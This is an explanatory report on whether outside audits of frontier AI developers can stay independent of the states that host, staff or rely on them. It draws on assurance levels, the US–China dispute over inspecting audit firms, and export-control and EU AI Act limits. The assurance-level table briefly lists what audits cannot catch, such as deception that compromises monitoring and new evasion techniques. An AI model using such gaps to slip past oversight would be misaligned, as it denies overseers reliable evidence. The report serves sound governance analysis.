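# Can third-party audits of AI systems remain independent of the states hosting them?

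## What an AI audit is, and which states can act on it

An AI audit is an examination of an AI developer by an outside party, who uses non-public information to check the developer's claims, systems and practices. People want such audits for much the same reason they want audited company accounts, because the developer knows far more about its product than a buyer, an insurer or a government does, and it earns money when the product looks safe. Most of the strongest AI models come from companies in the United States and China, but the computers those companies rent, the auditors they work with and the people who use the models may be anywhere. Each state involved has laws that reach some part of the audit, and some of these states are rivals. So besides whether the company is honest, there is the question of whether the auditor can stay independent of these states, and whether a foreign government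 could tell.

### What the auditor examines

The most detailed account of AI auditing is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It defines an audit as two activities, both of which need deep access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims, for example that a training run used a stated amount of computing power. The auditor also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a regulation, an industry norm or the company's own safety policy.

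An AI audit covers the models, the computers and the company's decisions. A model is a very large set of numbers (the "weights") produced by training, and a product adds filters, instructions and tools around it. A developer has many models at once, including cheap and expensive ones, special builds for a customer or a government agency, and research versions used only inside the company. An auditor who tests only the flagship can be right about that model and still give a misleading picture of the company. Even a single product can change during an audit, since loosening a filter or connecting a new tool alters what the model can do while the weights stay the same.

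The computers matter partly because they hold the weights, which a thief could copy, and partly because records of their use show what the company has been doing. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power. An auditor who knows how much the company had, and can trace how it was used, can look for any that is unaccounted for. The gap might come from bad bookkeeping or from a training run that the company kept quiet. Brundage and colleagues call this tracing compute accounting. They concede that it is technically hard, and that in a shallow audit the auditor will probably have to take the company's word.

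To understand how the company makes decisions, the auditor asks who approves a release, how internal reports get written and what happens when safety staff object. The answers help the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

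Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model just before its release, which leaves most of this out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

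A lot of work called an "audit" is much less thorough than this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that most of those it collected had no external, independent auditor, and that more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that it does not require access to the code, the development process or the people.

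### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit can mean three weeks of test questions or several years of work inside the company, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level indicates how much a reader of the audit still has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
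| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; training data; compute accounting; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
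| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently selected teams with access to the whole organisation; tamper-evident logs; short-notice visits to sites | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose guesses, given with "very high uncertainty". It is more useful to compare the levels by what an auditor could honestly report. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, and after an AAL-3 audit, that the company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

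AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are good at catching mistakes but poor at catching lies. At AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3 the auditor drops that assumption but still assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues add that a very sceptical party, one who expects the company to exploit any opening, would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. A rival government would probably be that sceptical. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for such parties, borrowing from the verification of arms treaties, and suggest that it may one day be used to verify an American–Chinese agreement on AI safety. It relies heavily on hardware checks and cryptographic records.

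In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon. Practice has advanced considerably since then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, more non-public information and more editorial freedom than in earlier outside evaluations. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. METR's first study under close access followed in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, and METR accepted no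 payment.

OpenAI has been more cautious. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but complained that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

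By length and depth, these engagements look like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3, notably access to staff and, in METR's case, refusal of payment from the auditee. At eleven weeks or four months, they fall far short of an engagement of several years with authority to examine anything. AAL-4 remains a research aim. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so more audits are coming.

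### What independence means

The assurance levels measure how much an auditor can find out. Whether the auditor is free to find it out, and to publish it, is a separate matter. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, break independence into three conditions and treat all of them as necessary:

- **Freedom of judgement.** Evaluators choose their methods, interpret the evidence and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access.
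- **Capacity.** They can run the tests and run them again.
- **Continuity.** They can keep the work going over time, for instance when the next model comes out.

An evaluator can design tests without controlling the resources needed to run them. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues note that this does not prove Kenya could not have repeated the test. But they also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the resources behind them never achieved more than partial independence. Twelve projects is a small sample, but the pattern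 is to be expected because whoever owns the computers can end the project.

The usual worry is pressure from the company being audited, and most known remedies address it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free of "commercial or political influence", but nearly all the safeguards they spell out address commercial influence. They say that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, that payment should not depend on the result, that people who move between a company and its auditor should wait out a cooling-off period, and that no auditing firm should rely too heavily on one client's fees. Other industries often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees.

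None of these rules would stop a government from refusing an inspector a visa, threatening a firm's licence or ordering it to keep a finding secret, so an auditor can satisfy them all and still depend on a state. Conversely, a government testing institute may owe the developer nothing, but it is part of a state. The problem is greater at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues expect to need government involvement, and possibly security clearances and team members from several countries. Because states issue clearances, the kind of audit most likely to convince a rival also gives governments the most say over who may take part.

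An audit can also be independent without outsiders being able to confirm it. In METR's November study, Anthropic had the right to strike out non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company struck out a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic says the redactions protect confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is plausible. METR's judgement may have been entirely its own, but a reader in another country has to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed and Anthropic's account of why it is missing.

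The opposite case is an auditor whose records show no conflict of interest but whom a government or client pressures in private. Disclosure rules help less with this problem than with the first. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes to avoid "the appearance or the reality of conflict", and a foreign government can see little besides the appearance.

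### Host, home and relying states

A state can have any of three roles in an audit. The host state is where the audited developer or its computers are, and its law governs access to them. The auditor's home state is the one whose law binds the auditor or whose citizenship the inspector holds. The relying state has to decide whether to believe the result. One state may fill more than one role. Anthropic and METR are both American, so when METR audits Anthropic, the United States is both the host state and the auditor's home state, and every other government that reads the report is a relying state.

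Many governments depend heavily on AI audits that somebody else has made possible. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier developer of their own. Each has to govern models from companies it "cannot license or tax". Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study are binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

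Suppose a laboratory in country A rents computers in country B. A firm from country C audits the laboratory, and hospitals in country D will buy the laboratory's system if the audit is favourable. A and B are both host states, C is the auditor's home state, and D relies on the result.

Before any work starts, A can require, permit or forbid the audit, and C can decide whether the firm may offer such a service. D has some leverage because it can refuse to let its hospitals buy an unaudited system. Once the audit begins, A controls entry to the laboratory's offices and B controls entry to the data centre. If B refuses entry, the auditors can still interview staff and read records in A, but they cannot see the machines in the data centre.

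Once the auditors are inside, A's export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, and everyone sent by the firm from C may be a foreign national. A may also be cautious because C's government could later demand the auditors' notes. The tests run on machines in B. B's government, or an operator who answers to it, could cut off the auditors' access and, in the worst case, interfere with the records they rely on.

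When the firm writes its report, C has the most influence over it, through the firm's licence, its other contracts and its employees. A can still order the firm to leave out passages on grounds of national security. D then receives a report whose preparation it could not observe. D may reject a sound audit because it suspects that the firm wants to stay on good terms with A, or because it would rather its hospitals bought from a domestic company.

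A state can influence an audit in several ways. It can admit or exclude the auditor, and limit by law what foreigners may see. It can choose or employ the inspectors, pay or license the auditing firm, or run the tests through its own institute. It can control the machines that produce the evidence. It can also refuse to believe the report, unless rival states have agreed beforehand on a shared form of inspection.

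## Whether the auditor is let in: the American–Chinese dispute over company audits

A host state's simplest option is to keep the auditor out. For more than a decade, China refused to admit the American inspectors who check company audits. It let them in in 2022, when Chinese companies were about two years away from losing their American stock-exchange listings. The dispute was about financial audits, but an American AI auditor entering China would face many of the same objections, about state secrets, data leaving the country and who sits in on interviews.

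### Why the inspectors could not get in

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the accounting firms that audit companies with American listings. To inspect a firm, PCAOB staff pick some of its past audits, read the working papers that record them, and question the people who did the work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, supervises the PCAOB. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule* (2021), the PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. The same rules apply to foreign firms. When the system began in 2003, the Board received many requests to exempt them and granted none.

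An accounting firm in Beijing that audits a company listed in New York has to show its papers to the PCAOB, the U.S. audit regulator, but Chinese law restricted this. *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (Lee, 2022) traces the restriction to rules issued in 2009 by the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the country's stock-market regulator. A foreign regulator needed Chinese approval for any on-site inspection, and even then either Chinese officials had to lead it or the regulator had to rely on the results of a Chinese inspection. The accounting firm could not satisfy both governments. China was the host state, and the United States was both the inspectors' home state and the relying state, because American investors were buying the shares.

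The two sides tried twice to get round this. A 2013 memorandum let them exchange documents for investigations but, according to FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013), did not allow cross-border inspections. In 2016 they agreed on a pilot inspection of one mainland firm, but the PCAOB could not finish it, Lee writes, because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, citing sensitive information or state secrets. A 2019 amendment to Chinese law then barred foreign regulators from collecting evidence in China directly, and barred anyone from handing over documents about securities business without the CSRC's consent.

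In December 2021 the CSRC said, in a statement carried by the government website gov.cn, that it had proposed joint inspections several times. The offer was plausible, since the PCAOB works through cooperative arrangements with regulators in many countries. But a host that helps choose the files can steer inspectors away from the bad ones, and the inspectors would have no way of knowing. The PCAOB also doubted that China would keep to a deal. In a report that month, quoted by Thomson Reuters (2021), it complained that Chinese authorities "persistently have taken positions" that prevented agreements or stopped them from working.

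### A law with a deadline

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law in December 2020. Each year the PCAOB must decide whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting that jurisdiction's audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC lists the companies that use those firms. The original Act barred a company's shares from trading in the United States, on an exchange or over the counter, after three consecutive years on the list. Companies on the list must also disclose any government ownership and any directors who are Communist Party officials.

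The PCAOB made its first such determination in December 2021, against mainland China and Hong Kong, so trading bans could begin in 2024 (PCAOB, 2021). By November 2022, according to Lee, the SEC's final list included 165 Chinese companies.

The Act threatened companies that were not themselves withholding the papers. They could not order their auditors to break Chinese law, and the PCAOB had no means of punishing the CSRC. The Act therefore relied on Beijing to care about the companies' losses, which it had good reason to do. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) counted about 200 Chinese firms on American exchanges, worth some $1.3 trillion, and put the American stock market at 2.6 times the size of China's and Hong Kong's combined. It judged that the Act had probably pushed China into an agreement. The timetable was also set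 by statute, so American officials could not quietly extend it as a favour in negotiations.

The threat of delisting did not keep every company in the American market. Two weeks before the agreement, five of China's largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee interprets this as a likely signal from the Chinese government that the security risks of sharing data outweighed the benefits of the listing. By then, more than ten other Chinese companies had added a listing in Hong Kong, where their shares could still trade if they left the American exchanges. The threat is weakest against the companies whose files the host state most wants to protect, because the state will withdraw those companies.

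In December 2022 Congress shortened the period from three years to two, so a new refusal would now lead to bans sooner.

### What the two governments agreed

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and the Chinese Ministry of Finance signed a Statement of Protocol. The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders had to rely on official summaries, and the American and Chinese summaries differ. The American version below comes from the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of that day and from Lee's reading of the SEC's papers. The Chinese version comes from the CSRC's comments, which Lee and the Congressional Research Service both contrast with the American one. The account of what happened next comes from a second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), from December, and from the CSRC's answers to a reporter, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials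 Answered Reporter Question* (2022).

| Clause | American account | Chinese account | What happened in autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides plan inspections together; a portion of firms each year | The PCAOB chose two firms and eight audits, and reports no Chinese input |
| Working papers | Complete and unredacted; inspectors may only view certain restricted data | The Chinese side obtains the papers and hands them over | The PCAOB reports nothing withheld or redacted; the CSRC reports "proper treatment" of some data |
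| Interviews | Direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist | The CSRC arranged for the witnesses to appear, and Chinese officials took part |
| Keeping and passing on information | The PCAOB keeps what it needs and may pass it to the SEC for any purpose, including enforcement | Chinese data and secrecy laws govern transfers | Chinese authorities handed over two large batches of documents on time |

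Some of these differences may be only diplomatic wording. The PCAOB can pick the audits alone and then coordinate dates and rooms with the CSRC, and each side can describe that truthfully in its own way. Their accounts of the working papers are harder to reconcile. The CSRC says that it treated certain data, such as information identifying individuals, in line with the agreement, while the PCAOB says that it saw everything. Both could be right if "treatment" meant showing the data without handing over an ordinary copy, but a reader without the text of the agreement cannot confirm this.

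The Chinese summary also stressed that the audit firms, not the listed companies, were under inspection. But the SEC reserved the right to use the inspectors' findings in enforcement, which, as Lee points out, could in theory include action against the companies.

### The first inspections

The PCAOB chose which audits to inspect partly to test the promise of access. Its staff selected from the kinds of audit that Chinese authorities had earlier refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and of companies in sensitive industries. The firms inspected were KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. More than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong over nine weeks between September and November 2022.

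The PCAOB's inspectors began with five audits, then added one from each firm in which that firm had done only part of the work. On the first day of fieldwork, one of the firms disclosed something new, and the inspectors added an eighth. That late addition may be the best evidence that they chose freely. The PCAOB had told the firms and the Chinese authorities of its selections after the signing on 26 August, and Lee dates the start of inspections to 19 September. That left up to 24 days to tidy the first files, more warning than anyone had about the eighth.

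At the same time, the PCAOB took testimony for its investigations. It gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, the CSRC arranged for them to appear, and PCAOB staff finished taking testimony on schedule on 11 November. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 determination and announced that it had secured complete access for the first time.

The Act's only test is whether the PCAOB can inspect completely, and by the PCAOB's account it could. The test doesn't cover who controls the setting, and China required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong. Yiu, in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records*, reported that Beijing had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, so this was a real concession. But it also meant that the inspectors examined a Beijing-based firm from another city. The Congressional Research Service had warned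 beforehand that the requirement arguably let China control information and interactions.

The location of an inspection hardly matters for reading papers. It matters more when an inspector wants to speak to a junior employee who is not on any list, or to see whether the firm keeps other files. Interviews raise a similar difficulty, because an accountant may be less frank in front of officials from his own government. Neither regulator's account shows that anybody held back, though it would be hard for either regulator to show that nobody did.

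### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published its reports on the two firms in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each of these deficient audits, the inspectors concluded that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the client's accounts or financial controls. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the rates unacceptable but said they were in line with other first inspections around the world.

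The percentages need care because eight audits is a tiny sample and the inspectors deliberately look for risky ones. The PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) warns that the selection does not necessarily represent the firm's work. A deficiency also does not prove that the client's accounts were wrong, and the inspectors found no audit at KPMG Huazhen in which the opinion was incorrect. They often cannot tell whether accounts are wrong, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the client has made public, and have no direct access to the client's managers or books.

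Some of the faults could also occur in audits of AI developers. To test whether a client properly approved changes to its computer systems, KPMG Huazhen sampled from a list of changes without checking that the list was complete. An AI auditor who samples training runs from a developer's own log can make the same mistake, and a run missing from the log will never be sampled.

The inspections also led the PCAOB to fine three firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023 (PCAOB, 2023). The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* on the case describes widespread sharing of answers to internal training tests at PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms, which had failed to detect or prevent it. The Hong Kong firm paid $4 million. Shandong Haoxin, the smallest of the three, had falsified an audit report and passed off another firm's work as its own. The PCAOB fined it and four of its auditors a combined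 $940,000.

The PwC case is also evidence that having inspectors on site made a difference. The firm maintained that it had reported the cheating itself, but the PCAOB's order, quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions three Chinese firms, including PwC affiliates*, disputes this. More than a thousand employees had downloaded two apps for sharing answers. According to the PCAOB, the firm disclosed the downloads only in September 2022, when inspectors on their first visit to Hong Kong asked directly about cheating.

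Access let inspectors find faults, but it is harder to tell whether it also makes audits better. Firms have a year to correct the weaknesses in quality control that inspectors report to them, and the PCAOB publishes those that a firm fails to correct. Readers cannot judge whether a firm is improving simply by comparing its inspection reports, because, as the PCAOB cautions, inspectors often look at a different mix of audits each time.

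### Whether the access has lasted

The PCAOB expected its 2023 inspections to reach firms auditing 99 per cent of the relevant market, up from 40 per cent in 2022. Its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no determination currently in effect, so access officially counts as complete.

By February 2026, though, doubts had returned in Washington. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had told the Senate Banking Committee that new PCAOB members would examine whether access in China was really "robust". The suspicion that China might be gaming the agreement was not a finding, but the head of the agency supervising the PCAOB was still asking about access more than three years after the Board had declared the problem solved.

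In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and on 14 October met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first such trip to the mainland by a PCAOB head in the agreement's four years, and reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards. The China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) ties the visit to growing scrutiny of the agreement in Washington. The Shanghai inspection removes one of the objections of 2022, that the work happened only in Hong Kong, but does not settle who attends the interviews.

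### Whether AI has a comparable lever

The Act worked because Chinese companies could keep their American stock listings only with American permission, and because losing them would hurt Beijing. The pressure to comply also continues, since the listings remain valuable and the PCAOB can reconsider its decision every year.

Opening the files also required China to give up relatively little. Lee quotes a CSRC official as saying that audit papers generally contain no state secrets. That would be hard to say of a frontier AI developer's weights or training methods, which secrecy and export laws may protect. The host state would have to give up more in an AI audit, so the relying state would need to threaten a bigger loss or offer a bigger reward.

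Without either, a visitor depends on goodwill. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology firms declined to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip in July 2026. The visitors had arrived while the United States was accusing one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of improperly using Anthropic's models. The delegation was very different from an audit team, but it had no leverage comparable to a trading ban.

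Congress could in principle use stock listings as leverage again over a few AI developers. Alibaba and Baidu both build large AI models and have American listings, which Congress could make conditional on an AI audit. DeepSeek has no American listing to lose, and Alibaba's shares also trade in Hong Kong, which makes leaving New York easier than it was for the companies the Act first threatened.

Access to customers looks more promising as leverage, but its strength depends on the country using it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so China cannot threaten to shut them out. Many Chinese developers release open weights, which an American company can download for free, so a US sales ban would cost those developers little and would be difficult to enforce against copies already in use. The threat is stronger where a developer earns a lot in a market it does not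 control. A bloc the size of the European Union could plausibly make auditors' access a condition of sale. Most of the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied probably could not, because a developer could leave any one of their markets, and losing the product might hurt the country's hospitals and businesses more than losing the revenue would hurt the developer.

The United States has advanced chips that Chinese developers want, but it already restricts their export on security grounds, so it cannot threaten those restrictions as a penalty for refusing inspection. To use chips as the Act used stock listings, Washington would have to offer to sell more of them in return for inspection and be willing to complete the sale. It would have less leverage after delivery, because the chips would keep working even if China refused later inspections.

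Rented computing power is closer to a stock listing, because the customer needs it continuously and the provider can switch it off. A state could therefore require cloud companies on its territory to serve only those large developers that admit auditors. That state would also host the machines, and could order the data centre to let the auditors in. The threat of losing service would put pressure on a developer that rents most of its computing abroad, though one with time to plan could move its work to another country's data centres. It would not affect a developer that trains its models on its own machines at home.

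## Laws that limit what a foreign auditor may see of an AI system

Even when foreign inspectors are allowed in, as the PCAOB's were in Hong Kong, the host state's law may forbid the company to show them what they ask to see. The table pairs what an AI auditor needs with the main American and Chinese laws that could keep a foreign auditor from getting it.

| What the auditor needs | United States | China |
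|---|---|---|
| Model weights and source code | Export controls, if the technology needs a licence; classification, for versions built for the government | Data Security Law, if officials have designated the data "important"; State Secrets Law, if officials rule it a secret |
| Training data | Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive personal data, for auditors tied to China, Russia and a few other countries | Data-export rules for "important" and personal data |
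| Logs of use | The same Justice Department rule | The same data-export rules, which also cover viewing from abroad |
| Internal documents | Export controls, if the documents reveal controlled technology; classification, for government work | State Secrets Law; Counter-Espionage Law |
| Staff interviews | The same limits, since a conversation can be an export | The same secrecy duties, which bind the employee |
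| Data centre | Clearance rules at classified sites; export controls on chip designs | Rules for critical information infrastructure; Counter-Espionage Law |

Neither country bans foreign AI audits outright. Most of these laws apply only once an official has decided that a particular item falls under them, so an auditor can agree on terms with a developer and then lose access partway through the audit.

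### When showing something counts as exporting it

Under the American Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. Under the regulations, a release can be spoken or visual, so an interview can count. For an audit team, each member's citizenship or permanent residency matters more than the firm's address. If a London firm sends a French engineer and a Chinese engineer, the developer may be exporting to France and to China.

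An American developer needs a licence to export model weights only if a rule requires one. The Biden administration planned a control category for weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Without that category, a developer could ordinarily show its weights to a British auditor without a licence, though not to an auditor from an embargoed country or a blacklisted firm. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by confidential letter.

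On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which it considered a minor problem. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

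The order was broad enough to cover auditors, though it was not aimed at them. The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the letter's terms its foreign staff would have needed a licence to repeat the work. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while some American companies kept an earlier preview version. On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It dropped the remaining controls within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile.

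Harvard Law Review's essay argues that the regulations probably do not reach someone who only sends prompts to a model. Such a user never sees the weights or the source code, Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a determined user can train a copy of a model from its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds that people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports do not cover finished programs. A company sued over the order on 23 June, and members of Congress had already asked Commerce for the order's legal basis in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). The head of the export-control bureau later told a House committee that no other agency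 had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

This argument would help an auditor who only queries a model, as at AAL-1, but not one who needs to see its weights, as at AAL-3. The same essay concedes that access to weights probably is a release, so the legal risk grows with the depth of the audit. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, which will bring more of their work clearly under export law. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because the regulations exempt widely available software.

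Export controls are not publicly known to have stopped any AI audit in progress. The closest documented case is a refusal of access with no reported legal order behind it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK institute for testing beforehand, although it had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not establish why. British officials reportedly saw a protectionist shift among American companies, but caution after the June order or an ordinary commercial decision could also explain the refusal.

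### Classified work and state secrets

American classification is narrower than export control in one respect, because Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company's ordinary commercial model does not meet that test merely by being powerful. Officials can classify a version built for an intelligence agency, along with records of how the agency uses it. Security clearances normally go only to American citizens, so a foreign auditor would have to exclude that part of the company's work from the audit and say so in its report.

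The US Atomic Energy Act treats information on nuclear weapon design as "restricted data" wherever it comes from, including a private laboratory. An auditor testing whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon would need that information to judge the model's answers. A foreign auditor without access to it may have to rely on the US government's assessment of one of the most serious risks an audit could examine.

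China's rules leave much to officials' discretion. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. A private audit firm is neither, so the article would not directly cover disclosure to one, but it might cover disclosure to a foreign regulator or a firm working on a regulator's behalf. Separate rules require a government security assessment before a company exports "important" data, and letting someone abroad query a database in China counts as an export. Since March 2024, a company has not had to treat its data as important unless the authorities have notified it or published a designation, but they could still designate data that an auditor needs.

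China's State Secrets Law covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. If it is unclear whether something is secret, the national or a provincial secrecy office decides. A revision in force since May 2024 also protects the "work secrets" of state bodies, which are not state secrets but whose disclosure would do some harm. This could matter for a developer with government customers. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law puts the auditor at personal risk, because it extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security.

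China is not known to have applied these laws to an AI auditor, but few foreign auditors have been in a position where it could. The closest comparison is due diligence, the vetting of companies for investors. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and detained five of its Chinese employees. They later fined the firm for carrying out statistical surveys without approval. A developer would probably consider this case when deciding whether to let its staff talk to a foreign auditor.

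### The European Union asks to see American models

The European Union wants to inspect AI models built under other countries' laws. Its AI Act applies to any company whose models reach users in the Union, wherever the company is based, and requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 93 it can require changes to the model, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. The law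 firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the three articles provides for a search of the developer's offices or data centres, so the Commission can ask for much of what an AAL-2 auditor sees but cannot carry out unannounced inspections.

Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the recipients. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies guard models against theft, how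 much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The question about evaluators gives the EU a role in overseeing other people's audits, as well as possibly conducting its own.

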